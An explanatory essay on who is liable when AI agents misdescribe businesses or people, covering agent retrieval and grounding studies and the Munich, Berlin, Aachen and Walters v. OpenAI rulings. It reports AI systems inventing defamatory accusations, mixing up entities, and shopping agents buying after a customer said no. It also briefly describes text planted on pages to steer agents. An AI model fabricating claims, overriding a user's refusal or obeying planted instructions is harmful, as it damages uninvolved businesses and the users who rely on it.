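# Who bears responsibility when an AI agent misrepresents a third party to its user

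## How an AI agent describes other parties, and who is involved

An AI agent is a system, built on a language model, that looks up information and takes actions for a user, such as booking a table or buying a printer. To do this, it has to describe shops, people and organisations that take no part in the conversation. If it describes one of them incorrectly, the user may pass over a good supplier, and the supplier may lose work without learning why. Most countries have not settled who is responsible for that loss. Responsibility could fall on the company that runs the agent, the user who relied on it, the source of the information or, if it published misleading data about itself, the business that the agent described. Courts have only begun to deal with such cases. In 2026, for example, a Munich court held Google liable for calling two publishers fraudsters. Courts draw on rules from older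 disputes over newspapers, credit reports and careless advice.

Agents of this kind are now ordinary consumer products. Google offers to phone garages, hair salons and pet groomers near a user to ask about prices and availability. Clemence (2026) announced a Google service that helps British users plan a night out and reserve a table, in *Booking restaurants in the UK just got easier with AI in Search*.

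In a hypothetical case, a user planning a lunch for sixty people asks an agent to find and hire a local caterer. The agent reports that health inspectors closed caterer A last spring for poor hygiene, and it books a rival. The inspectors had actually closed caterer B, a firm in the next town with a nearly identical name. Caterer A has a clean record, but it has lost the job and doesn't know it.

### From request to booking

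*MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025) divides a shopping agent's work into searching several shops, identifying suitable products, comparing them and completing a purchase. An agent hiring a caterer follows much the same steps. In either case, comparing the options also requires the agent to decide which facts belong to which business and to put those facts into words for the user.

An agent's description of a business depends on what its search finds, and many businesses block agents or publish too little for them to use. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) assessed 330 online merchants under declared agent profiles, but found enough evidence to rank only 115 of them and could work out the all-in price at only 18. If caterer A's website blocks the agent, the agent's answer will leave out the firm's latest inspection certificate and rely on what other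 people have written about the firm. This can lead to a misleading omission, where each sentence is true but a missing fact changes the overall impression. For example, an agent could correctly report that inspectors once shut caterer A's kitchen but leave out that the cause was a burst pipe and the closure lasted an afternoon.

An agent can also miss information when it reads a page. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, put unguessable codes into pages on servers they controlled, asked commercial AI search services about those pages, and compared the answers with the servers' logs. If a service returned a code, it had read that part of the page. The services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all missed text that appears only when a browser runs the page's JavaScript, the code many sites use to build what visitors see. xAI's service read the first half megabyte of a long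 page and dropped the rest without telling the user. OpenAI's downloaded test files in eight formats and then rejected four of them. All three ignored JSON-LD, a block of machine-readable facts that a site publishes about itself, so even a caterer's careful JSON-LD profile can go unread. Kim, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticShop*, tested agents on shopping across the open web and found that they struggled to take prices and reviews into account, largely because they handled dynamic content badly.

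Outdated data enters at the same step, because these three services keep copies of pages and use them to answer other users. After Chen and colleagues changed a test page, OpenAI's service began to give updated answers about half an hour later, but about 60% of its follow-up answers were still out of date after it had fetched the new version. Anthropic's and xAI's services kept giving the old content for a day or more. The answers did not show how old the copy was. If the inspectorate had entered the closure under the wrong firm and corrected it at nine in the morning, an agent could still repeat the error to a customer that evening, and caterer A could not discover the problem by checking the corrected register.

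A page may also contain planted text, which is wording that someone put there to steer an agent. Examples are a competitor's made-up news item about caterer A, or an instruction in invisible type to recommend the competitor. A language model receives the page and the user's request as one stream of text and does not reliably keep the two apart.

In the caterer's case, however, the pages were accurate and current. The agent mistook one caterer for another, attaching caterer B's closure to caterer A. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) describes a system that turned questions into database queries and confused people in company records in the same way. When asked about Monica Lozano, it listed companies that included Mondelez and Ternium, which belonged to the entries for Mariano and Santiago Lozano. It had matched on the name because the question supplied only a name.

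Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, formally define this kind of error as taking the action the user meant, but on the wrong person or record. They tested five models on 60 office tasks, such as "email Alex about the launch", using six control methods. No run chose the wrong tool, but with the methods that let the agent act immediately, 24 to 26% of runs acted on the wrong person or record. These errors disappeared when the system first listed every candidate that fit the request and asked the user if more than one remained, although the agents then finished fewer tasks without help.

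The one-quarter figure can't be applied to everyday requests, because the two researchers designed their tasks to make mix-ups likely. Their result does show that prevention takes little effort. Asking the user one question, or comparing the address in the register with the one on caterer A's website, would have been enough to tell the two firms apart.

An agent can also add claims that no source contains. The usual safeguard is grounding, which means tying each statement in an answer to a source that supports it, but this only partly works. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes citations to pages that do not exist from citations to real pages that do not support the statement. For support, it quotes scores from a benchmark of 100 research tasks, ranging from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Anthropic's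 Claude with search. The audit in *DeepTRACE* (2025) had far worse results, with 97.5% of statements from Perplexity's research agent and 74.6% from YouChat's having no support in the system's own sources.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the benchmark checks only claims that carry a citation, while the audit also counts sentences without one. The audit also used debate questions, which invite sweeping answers. Both results cover systems from 2025. The average matters little to caterer A, because it loses the booking over a single unsupported statement ("inspectors closed it last spring", when the record shows no closure).

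In the last step, the agent acts on what it has told the user. A user who reads a false statement has time to doubt it, but not if the agent has already made a booking based on it. In *ShopSimulator* (2026), a test of shopping agents with simulated customers, nearly 80% of the errors at the moment of purchase were cases where the agent bought without confirming the details or after the customer had said no. The figure comes from the failed runs of one 2025 model, so it is a poor guide to how often today's agents do this. But it shows that an agent can skip the one moment when the user could have phoned caterer A to check.

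### Who is involved, and who has a contract with whom

The user is the person or organisation the agent works for. The operator is the company that offers the agent, and the model developer trains the language model inside it. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes a market in which operators mostly get their models from another company, although OpenAI and Google both develop models and operate agents. A source is any page, register, feed or database the agent takes information from, in this case the inspectorate's register. The described party is Caterer A.

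The contract between the user and the operator shifts risk towards the user. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), users accept that output may fail to "accurately reflect real people, places, or facts", and they must evaluate it before they use it. They must not use output about a person for decisions with a legal or material impact on that person, such as hiring or lending. OpenAI limits its total liability to $100 or a year's fees, whichever is greater. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add that users are responsible for what its agents do and buy on their behalf. European consumers get more protection, because OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* commit the company to "reasonable skill and care".

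It is unclear how far such clauses hold. An agent would save users little work if they had to verify everything it said, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that American courts may refuse to enforce a disclaimer that puts all responsibility on the user. Model developers use similar clauses with operators that buy access to their models. OpenAI's *Business terms*, for example, make the business customer solely responsible for how it uses the output and for checking the output's accuracy.

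The booking creates one more contract, between the user and the rival caterer. In the United States, 49 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that probably lets an agent bind its user even when no human has looked at the deal, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The user may withdraw if the system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct an error. That exception fits a wrong quantity in the order better than a false belief about a competitor. Sources mostly have no contract with anyone in the chain. A publisher can use robots.txt, a file that lists which pages automated visitors may read, but OpenAI's and xAI's fetchers did not follow it when Chen and colleagues tested them.

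Caterer A usually has no contract with any of these parties, so it isn't bound by a $100 cap or by a clause that makes the user responsible for the agent's acts. In principle it can sue any of them, but it may never learn that it has a reason to, because the statement appeared on one user's screen. Its web server may have recorded no visit, since a service can answer many users from one stored copy, and a visit from xAI's fetcher would look like one from an ordinary browser. The user is also unlikely to visit caterer A's site. In a Pew Research Center study that Chen and colleagues cite, Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary in only 1% of cases. Some businesses, however, are better placed. A garage that gets a call from Google's system at least knows that somebody asked, and OpenAI now lets businesses claim and manage their ChatGPT listings under separate terms, which gives some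 described parties a contract.

Gabison and Xian describe how an outsider could hold the companies and users behind an agent liable under American law. If a court treats the agent as a product, the provider may face strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. If the court treats it as a service, the outsider has to prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The user, who delegated the task, could be liable for choosing an unsuitable agent or failing to supervise it. Gabison and Xian see a case for placing the burden on providers, because users may be unable to spot or repair a defect. These general grounds for liability suit physical injury better than a lost booking, and the law has more specific claims for harm caused by words.

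### The legal claims

Defamation law protects reputation. *Defamation*, from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sets out what a claimant must show in American law: a false statement of fact about itself that is damaging to its reputation, communication of that statement to at least one other person, and fault. For some statements, the claimant must also prove a specific loss. Lawyers call the communication "publication" even if only one person reads it, so the agent's message to its user can qualify. Truth is a complete defence. To show fault, private claimants need to prove only negligence, but public figures must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, a standard called actual malice that few of them meet.

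English law also requires serious harm to reputation. In *George v Cannell and another* (2024), the UK Supreme Court recounts that a recruitment consultant's defamation claim over statements to two people failed at trial for lack of such harm. This requirement is a real obstacle for a business that an agent has maligned to one user.

Injurious falsehood, which English courts call malicious falsehood, protects income. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Second, Torts* (1977), an influential summary of American case law, the claimant must prove that the statement was false, that it caused a financial loss, and that the publisher knew it was false or was reckless, not just careless. In one of the Institute's illustrations, a man tells a buyer that a certain importer does not deal in mahogany, knowing that it does. The buyer goes elsewhere, and the man is liable. In another,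 a cigarette company broadcasts a list of the ten most popular songs that leaves out some that belong there. The company is not liable because it believes the list is right, even though a diligent check would have exposed the mistake. The agent's remark about caterer A resembles the song list, at least until somebody sends the operator a notice that this particular statement is false.

It is arguable whether a story about hygiene is defamation or injurious falsehood. The Digital Media Law Project counts statements that injure a person in business or trade as defamatory. The American Law Institute treats criticism of only the quality of the goods or the character of the business as injurious falsehood, and finds defamation where the words imply dishonesty or the knowing sale of something defective. The choice matters to caterer A because negligence is enough for defamation but not for injurious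 falsehood. Proving loss is the other difficulty, though *Ratcliffe v Evans* (1892), an English case that the UK Supreme Court discusses at length, makes it easier. A newspaper had falsely reported that a boiler-maker had given up his business, and he kept his £120 in damages on evidence of a general fall in trade, without naming one lost customer.

A claim for negligent misstatement belongs to whoever relied on the false information. In the caterer's case that is the user, who may have paid the rival more. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known AI case of this type, an airline's website chatbot wrongly told a passenger that a bereavement discount was available after purchase. British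 Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages.

Air Canada misstated its own terms to its own customer, and the correct rule was on another page of its website. In the caterer's case, the operator describes an unrelated business and has no authoritative record of the facts, so the tribunal's reasoning does not apply to caterer A.

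Consumer law in the European Union and the United Kingdom similarly holds that a trader commits a misleading commercial practice when it gives consumers false information, or withholds information they need, in a way likely to change what they decide to buy. In *I'm a consumer rights expert*, an article for the British consumer organisation Which?, Downes reports that the Competition and Markets Authority holds retailers responsible for their own AI agents, even when another company designed them, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Downes says it is less clear who is responsible when ChatGPT or Gemini misrepresents somebody else's product.

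## Munich, 2026: Google is held liable for calling two publishers fraudsters

In January 2026, two Munich publishers had much the same problem as caterer A. Google's AI Overview, a text written by Google's AI that appears above the ordinary search results, attributed other companies' actions to them. Unlike caterer A, the publishers found out, complained and went to court. On 28 May 2026, the Regional Court (Landgericht, or LG) Munich I ordered Google to stop (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26).

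The order is an interim injunction, a ban that a court issues in urgent proceedings without a full trial. The parties only have to make their facts credible, for example with a sworn statement. The publishers asked for no money, so the court did not decide whether Google would owe damages for lost orders. But it had to decide whose statement an AI overview is, and the same question comes up whenever an AI agent describes a business in its own words.

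### From the first search to the hearing

The first publisher has twelve imprints and sells their books and magazines through an online shop, Verlagshaus24. The second, its subsidiary GeraMond, publishes mainly on technology and history. On 20 January, a search for the shop's name together with "Betrugsmasche" (German for "scam") produced the first overview. Google's autocomplete had suggested that word after the shop's name.

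The overview, which LG München I reproduces, began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It then listed features of the supposed scam: subscriptions that customers took out unknowingly, demands for payment from people who had already paid, digital issues that stayed locked, unanswered letters, and frequent name changes to cover the firm's tracks. It closed with advice on refusing payment and a warning to be extremely careful. A second search on 26 January produced a different text, which also began with "Yes" and added invoices for "premium gold packages" after phone calls that many customers could not remember. Both overviews linked to a law firm's article that warned about another company and mentioned neither publisher.

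On 2 February the publishers' lawyers wrote to Google by letter and email, demanding that it stop and sign an undertaking with a penalty for any repetition. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, and pointed to an online form. The publishers resubmitted their complaint through the form. On 10 February a new search still produced an overview similar in the main points. Google asked for more information on 24 February. The overview later changed, and the new text included a note not to confuse the publisher with a dubious firm that came up in similar contexts.

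The publishers submitted emails with attached copies of the overviews to show what Google had displayed in January. Caterer A would have no comparable evidence unless the agent's user had saved the conversation and passed it on.

Google argued that it runs a search engine, which automatically displays what other people have written, so it had to act only once somebody alerted it to an obvious violation. It said neither the letter nor the form had done so, because nobody could tell at a glance that the publishers had no connection with the other companies. Google also argued that it had done its duty anyway, since machine learning had revised the text and the old version no longer appeared.

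### Why the overview counted as Google's own statement

Two sections of the German Civil Code let a company demand an end to an unlawful attack on its business reputation. Unlike a claimant in an American defamation case, the company does not have to prove fault. It can bring the claim against a direct infringer, whose own conduct causes the harm, or an indirect infringer, who willingly contributes to harm that someone else causes.

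A search engine operator's liability depends on whether it only makes other people's pages findable or adopts their content as its own. It adopts the content if a reasonable average user, considering all the circumstances, would think the operator had taken responsibility for it. Courts should be cautious about reaching that conclusion. The distinction matters because a search engine that is only an indirect infringer can wait for a complaint before acting.

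The Munich court classed Google as a direct infringer, partly because of how the overview was written. Unlike a results list, which consists of links and short extracts, the overview answered the question with "Yes", sorted the material under its own headings and added recommendations. None of the linked pages had this structure. Google had also introduced the AI and offered it to users, and nobody else could influence its algorithms, so the judges attributed the text to Google.

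The judges gave more weight to the claims that appeared in no source. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies or accused them of constantly changing their name. The judges remarked that if the overview had only passed on search results, it would hardly have listed first an article that had nothing to do with the publishers. The unsourced claims had no outside author whom the court could have held responsible instead of Google.

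Both sides cited two rulings of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, that had limited Google's liability. The 2018 ruling concerned ordinary search results. The court reasoned that people cannot make sensible use of the internet without search engines, and that a duty to check every page in advance would threaten the whole business. It also noted that an operator usually has no contact with the people who write the pages it lists, so it cannot find out whether they are telling the truth. The operator therefore has to act only after it receives specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance.

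According to the Munich court, neither reason applies to an overview. Google can check its own text against the pages it is based on, without contacting anybody. An overview is also a convenience, since links already make the mass of data usable and search engines work without the extra text. At the hearing, Google's lawyers said that liability would make AI in search impossible, but they offered nothing to support this.

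In its 2013 autocomplete ruling, the Federal Court held Google responsible in principle for the word combinations it suggests, because Google's own program forms them, but required Google to act only once it knew of a possible violation. The Munich court thought an overview clearly goes further than a suggested search term, which leaves the user with a question that this overview had answered.

Google also argued that users can follow the links beside the text and know not to trust AI blindly. The court responded by citing older press cases, under which a newspaper can be liable for a false statement on its front page even if the article inside would have corrected it, because many people read only the front page. The overview was likewise complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that overviews would be much less useful if everybody had to check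 every link. Pew's finding that users hardly ever click the links inside Google's AI summaries supports the court's reasoning. An American court gave warnings far more weight in Walters v. OpenAI.

The strongest argument in the judgment is that nobody would otherwise have been answerable for a false and damaging statement. The publishers could not sue the law firm, because its article was about somebody else. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the publishers could not have stopped Google either, since it takes some research to establish that two companies are unconnected. Caterer A is in the same position, because the inspectors' register is correct and only the agent's sentence is wrong.

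The judges did not decide whether Google has to check overviews before anybody complains. They thought it conceivable that the duty to check begins only with a notice, but the publishers had given notice by email and through the form, and Google had still not compared its text with the sources. The judges rejected the further condition that the violation must be obvious. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), from the German law firm Grünecker, suggests that when the duty to check begins may affect operators more than whose statement an overview is. That seems right, because checking a text after a complaint takes little work, while checking every text in advance would mean running an automated comparison on answers that Google generates afresh for each search.

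The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online intermediaries, did not protect Google. Article 6 exempts hosting providers, which store other people's content, from liability for that content until they learn that it is illegal. The court held that the exemption does not cover a company's own statements. Article 6 also allows national courts to issue injunctions ordering even exempt providers to end a violation. The European Union's AI Act did not displace the publishers' claim either. To the extent that it already applied, it only gave them a right to complain to a supervisory authority, in addition to their rights under national law.

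### The ban, and Google's right to free expression

The court prohibited eight statements about the first publisher and seven about the second, as they appeared in the January overviews. These include the claims about scams, subscription traps and a connection with the other companies. Each breach can cost Google up to €250,000, and the judges refused to limit the ban to Germany. The overview's wording had since changed, but the court still imposed the ban because Google had not signed an undertaking and, by its own account, could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the same statements again.

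Google could invoke freedom of expression, which German law grants in principle to foreign companies too. The constitution protects opinions more strongly than statements of fact, and people do not normally have to accept false statements of fact about themselves. The sentence about dubious business practices mixed fact and opinion, and the court treated it as an opinion, which favoured Google. The court still prohibited the sentence because the opinion rested mainly on the claim that the publishers were connected with the other companies. The publishers had submitted a sworn statement that no such connection existed, and Google offered nothing specific to rebut it.

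The judges also gave Google's interest less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion. The opinion did not express what anyone at Google believed, and the judges saw the overview mainly as part of Google's business. An operator is therefore responsible as a speaker would be, but gets only part of a speaker's protection. This is consistent, because a company can be responsible for what its product publishes without holding the views the product generates, and freedom of opinion mainly protects people who hold views.

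The publishers lost on two points. One was the claim that they work with a certain debt collection agency, which the court did not prohibit. Working with such an agency does not damage a firm's reputation, so the publishers had to show that the claim was false, and their sworn statement did not mention it. Google had to show that the damaging claims were true.

The court also refused to prohibit the statement that the publishers sell subscriptions and collect debts in a dubious way. It held that neither overview contained this statement and that readers might at most infer it. This looks like a mistake, because the first overview, as the judgment reproduces it, ends with a warning about a known scheme in almost exactly those words. The refusal cost the publishers little, since Google has to pay 80% of the court costs and each publisher 10%.

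### Berlin: a summary of other people's content

Four days later, on 1 June 2026, another regional court described the same kind of text very differently. The applicant in LG Berlin II (2026) (case 52 O 62/26 eV) belongs to a perfume group and distributes well-known brands. Users who asked for "scent twins" of these brands, meaning cheaper imitations, got a list with links to the sellers. The list appeared both in AI Overviews and in AI Mode, a part of the search engine where users can ask the AI questions and follow up on its answers. The company asked the court to ban the use of its brand names in these texts under trade mark law and unfair competition law, but lost on both grounds.

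A trade mark owner can act only against somebody who uses the mark in their own commercial communication and controls that use. The European Court of Justice held in 2010 that a search engine that sells a mark to advertisers as a keyword does not use the mark itself, but only creates the technical conditions for the advertisers to use it. The Berlin judges applied the same reasoning to the AI texts. They held that a reasonably attentive user recognises a new format for search results and does not expect the operator to create content of its own. They thought this would be true even if the text did not refer to its sources. The content depends on what third parties have published, and the operator does not steer it. Advertisements for imitations above some of the overviews did not change the result.

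The competition claim failed because a perfume distributor and a search engine do not compete, and because the operator earned nothing from the links in the text. A business in a similar position may instead have a claim under antitrust law. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that the Frankfurt Regional Court regards false AI texts as a possible obstruction of competition under that law, though only under certain conditions.

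Differences in the legal tests and the facts limit how far the Munich and Berlin rulings contradict each other. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, treats both as answers to the question of when a platform has to treat an AI text as its own statement. But the Berlin court had to decide whether the operator was using the brand names in its own marketing. A company can make a statement about a perfume without marketing it, so its ruling does not settle who is responsible for a false accusation. In the Berlin case, the linked shops did compare their products with the branded perfumes, and the AI had summarised those comparisons. The applicant also made clear that it was not accusing the operator of ignoring a notice.

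The courts still disagree about how users understand the text and who controls it. They reached opposite conclusions about what a reasonable user would think, and neither cited a survey of actual users. On control, the Munich judges stressed that only Google can influence its algorithms, while the Berlin judges stressed that the operator does not determine the outcome of a search. Both points are accurate as far as they go, since Google decides how its system selects and combines pages, but nobody at Google decides what it will write about a particular publisher. However, the Berlin court's explanation that the text depends entirely on what third parties have published fails when the AI makes up something that no third party has published.

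Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach. The firm's lawyers doubt that putting information into sentences should automatically make it the operator's own, since search engines have always ranked and arranged information automatically. They expect that liability for every answer would lead operators to suppress too much. The concern is serious because an operator could protect itself by refusing to pass on any criticism of a business, even if justified. The Munich order reduces this risk by prohibiting particular statements in a particular context.

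Their other argument is weaker. They find support for Berlin in a European code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, which does not treat every output of an AI model as written by its provider. By their own account the code is not binding and deals with transparency, documentation and risk management, so it is little help in deciding who should be responsible for a false accusation.

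The Berlin description also fits an AI agent less well than a search page. The user still finds the ordinary results below an AI overview, and the Berlin judges relied on this. An agent that has just hired a caterer reports a decision and explains it, and the user has little reason to read that as a new format for search results.

### Aachen: a doctor confused with another professor

*Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes an order from a third regional court, in Aachen, in a case of mistaken identity in AI Mode. The court issued the order on 24 September 2026 (case 8 O 268/26). The applicant, a doctor and professor, had been a senior physician at a university hospital until the end of June. On 28 August, a colleague told him what AI Mode produced when someone entered his name with the German word for suspension from work.

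According to *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026), the text read like a factual report. It claimed that the doctor had harassed his secretary on a business trip, lost his post, and received a six-figure settlement and a suspended sentence for sexual coercion. None of this was true of him, and nobody had ever brought charges against him. The AI had apparently attached his name to the story of another former senior employee of the same hospital. The newspaper articles it linked to as sources did not mention his name.

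The doctor wrote to Google the same day, explained the mix-up and asked it to delete the text. Google replied that it would take no action. His lawyer sent a formal warning on 15 September, also without success, and further searches produced similar texts. The court then prohibited three versions of the text, less than four weeks after the colleague's call. Löffel Abrar's *Google-KI behauptet Falsches?* points out that the court did so without hearing Google first.

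The Aachen judges expressly followed the Munich court, reasoning that AI Mode produces new statements by evaluating and combining other people's content, that Google provides it, and that Google can compare the result with the sources. They also relied on Google having known about the error and refused to act, so the order does not settle whether an operator is liable before it receives a notice. The Munich court had left that question open too.

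The court is less convincing when it says that Google could easily have checked the statements because its own AI would have identified them as false if given the doctor's objections. An AI system that withdraws a statement when somebody objects may also withdraw a true one, so a person with a real conviction could object to have a true statement about it removed. Comparing the text with the linked articles would have been the better test, because it would have shown at once that the articles did not name the doctor.

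*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal the Munich judgment, which was not yet final. Google said that the vast majority of its overviews provide accurate information. On 15 October, Pfitzer still treated the judgment as the leading authority and mentioned no decision on the appeal. The Munich, Berlin and Aachen decisions all come from regional courts in urgent proceedings, and a higher court may yet rule differently.

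### When the false claim does stand in a source

In both injunction cases, no source contained the central accusation. Often, though, an AI repeats someone else's error. The Munich judgment touches on this situation because Google tried to show that some of the accusations had a basis. It submitted customer reviews and forum posts that complained about unjustified reminders, missing or late deliveries, poor customer service and changes of name.

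The court found that some of the reviews did not support the overview. Customers had complained about how the publishers handled subscriptions, but nobody had reported taking one out unknowingly. Where a review matched the overview, the court held that a post by an unknown user does not make an accusation credible, because review portals check posts only after somebody complains. Google had not shown that it or its AI had examined the reviews in any way. It also could not claim to have only passed on other people's words, because it had used the reviews to write sentences that did not appear in them in that form.

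Read literally, this makes an operator responsible for almost every false and damaging claim that its AI takes from a source, because language models nearly always rephrase their sources. The operator would then have to show that the statement is true, not just that the AI took it from a source.

Other courts seem unlikely to go that far, because the rest of the Munich reasoning fits faithful summaries badly. Comparing the overview with its sources would not reveal a false claim, because the sources would make the same claim. The party described could still sue the author of the source, so it would not be left without protection. A court could hold operators liable for what their AI invents and treat faithful summaries more leniently without contradicting the Munich or Berlin result.

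Suppose the inspectors had entered the closure under caterer A's name by mistake, and the agent had repeated the entry accurately. Caterer A could ask the inspectors to correct the register, and could cite the Munich passage on reviews in a claim against the operator. The operator would reply that an official register deserves more trust than anonymous reviews. That is a good reply, because the court objected to the reviews for being anonymous and unchecked. It would no longer be a good reply if the agent kept using a stored copy of the old entry after the inspectors had corrected the register.

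An operator can lower its risk by having the agent attribute claims to their sources. If an agent writes that two customers on a review portal complained about late deliveries, the user can weigh the complaints and the operator can prove that they were made. If it writes that the caterer delivers late, it presents the complaints as fact. But attribution may not be a complete defence, because the Munich order forbids Google to spread the accusations as well as to make them.

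## Walters v. OpenAI: a false accusation its reader did not believe

A year before the Munich judgment, an American court reached the opposite result in a case about a similar accusation. ChatGPT had told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI on three grounds, each sufficient by itself. The journalist was an unusual reader, though, because he already had the real document and soon established that the accusation was false.

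### The exchange of 3 May 2023

That day the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF) sued the attorney general of Washington State over his office's investigation of the group. Frederick Riehl, who edits the gun-rights site AmmoLand.com, sat on SAF's board and had been a friend of Walters for more than ten years. He had a press release about the lawsuit, with a link to the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reconstructs what he did next from the chat logs and his testimony.

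Riehl pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. In a new conversation, he pasted only the link. ChatGPT answered that it had no internet access and could not read documents, which was true of that version. Riehl sent the link again, and ChatGPT produced a summary of a different lawsuit, about an SAF treasurer and chief financial officer who had embezzled funds. When Riehl asked once more, it named the man as Mark Walters, who had never held either post. It then supplied the text of an entire complaint, *Gottlieb v. Walters*, in which SAF's founder, Alan Gottlieb, was supposedly suing him. The case number belonged to an unrelated case.

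Riehl searched online for the accusation, found nothing and phoned Gottlieb, who told him it was made up. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) reports that Riehl knew within an hour and a half that the summary was false. He published nothing. The next day he and Walters typed in the same requests but could not reproduce the error.

Walters sued a month later. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, the court at first let the case proceed without explaining why. After both sides gathered evidence, it granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case before trial when no important fact is in dispute.

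### Why the court found no statement of fact

In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the claimant. This requirement protects satire, among other things. AEI, a Washington think tank, cites the preacher Jerry Falwell, who lost a libel claim over a crude parody in *Hustler* because the jury thought no reasonable reader would take it as fact.

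Judge Cason also held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken ChatGPT's text as fact. A line under the text box warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", and the terms of use gave a similar warning. ChatGPT had also told Riehl that it could not open the link and that its knowledge ended in September 2021, long before the lawsuit. Riehl had seen it produce "flat-out fictional" answers before. He also had the actual complaint, and as a board member he knew that Walters did not manage SAF's money.

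The evidence that Riehl disbelieved the accusation was less clear than the order suggests. OpenAI quoted his testimony that he "knew something was off" as soon as he read about Walters. Walters (2025), in *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, quoted other parts of the same testimony, in which Riehl called the text "very convincing" and recalled "clearly suspecting Mark Walters". On this account, Riehl knew the accusation was false only after he spoke to Gottlieb. A judge considering summary judgment must view the facts in the light most favourable to the side opposing it, so a jury should arguably have decided what Riehl believed. One answer is that the test allows the reader "time for reflection", a phrase from the ruling that Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* highlights, so Riehl's suspicion matters less than the conclusion he reached after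 checking.

According to the passage Goldman quotes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a reasonable user would not have believed the accusation "without attempting to verify it". A deeper problem with this reasoning is that a reader can recognise a statement as a factual claim and still doubt that it is true. Riehl phoned Gottlieb because he thought the accusation might be true, which means he read it as a factual claim and not as a parody.

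*Large Libel Models?*, a 2023 article by the law professor Eugene Volokh, argues that a newspaper that calls a named man a child molester cannot escape liability by printing a front-page warning that it sometimes gets things wrong. A label marking the text as fiction may be different. Musser, Wang and Karr (2024), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Technology Law and Policy Clinic*, quoted the newspaper example to the Georgia court. They wrote for a New York University clinic that supported neither party, and argued that warnings should be only one factor. ChatGPT had undercut the warnings by claiming that it could read the document after all and then calling its own invention a "genuine legal complaint".

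In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley would count a disclaimer only if it makes the user understand that the output is untrue. A general warning about errors rarely does this, because it doesn't identify which sentence is wrong.

The ruling also has defenders. An AEI commentary argues that it encourages companies to be open about their products' faults. In *Inevitable Errors*, Lidsky and Daves argue that defamation law should leave "breathing space" for made-up statements, as it does for some human mistakes. In return, they would require companies to warn users and to keep search records for a limited time, so that people can prove what the system wrote about them. The records would help caterer A more than the warning would, because it has no copy of the agent's answer.

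In Reason's *The First Stab Theory*, Volokh describes what may be the best argument for immunity, that an AI answer gives the user a valuable first attempt at research. This fits Riehl's case well, because he did the rest of the research himself. But someone who asks an agent to find and book a caterer has handed over the whole job.

### The standard of care

Walters also had to show that OpenAI was at least negligent. The court asked what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, given the skill and experience normal in its profession. In *Gettner v. Fitzgerald* (2009), which OpenAI cited, the Georgia Court of Appeals had said that the profession sets this standard "to a substantial degree" and that proof would normally come from an expert. Walters had no expert, and nobody contradicted OpenAI's expert, Christopher White, who testified that every major language model sometimes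 makes things up and that OpenAI had gone to great lengths to reduce such errors, for example by training its models with human feedback.

OpenAI's conduct was therefore compared with that of other AI developers, although the legal test refers to a publisher. This made a large difference, because a newspaper that reported an embezzlement lawsuit without having seen the complaint would struggle to show that it had been careful. White testified that AI developers cannot feasibly monitor the accuracy of answers as their models generate them. If no developer checks its models' answers, a developer that doesn't check them meets the industry's standard. Goldman observes that OpenAI, as the largest company in the field, more or less sets its own standard and will probably always satisfy it, while smaller developers may not.

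The ruling does not have to lead that far, because it rests on a lack of evidence. Walters had not shown what procedures a reasonable company would have used, or that OpenAI had failed to use them. His main argument was that OpenAI should not have released ChatGPT knowing that it made things up. The court replied that this would amount to strict liability, since a developer would have to pay for every error however careful it had been. That is a sound answer to his argument, but it leaves open whether a particular safeguard was missing.

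Musser and colleagues had suggested framing that question in terms borrowed from product liability law. The claimant would have to either identify a different design, technically feasible and commercially realistic at the time, that would have prevented the statement, or show that the company supervised its system badly after release, for example by not filtering out a falsehood it could have blocked. They doubted that OpenAI could have prevented the statements about Walters. Yet ChatGPT had answered correctly the first time Riehl sent the link, and a safeguard that repeated this answer whenever a user sent a link would have prevented the accusation. Walters would have needed an expert to show that such a safeguard was practical in 2023, and he offered no such evidence.

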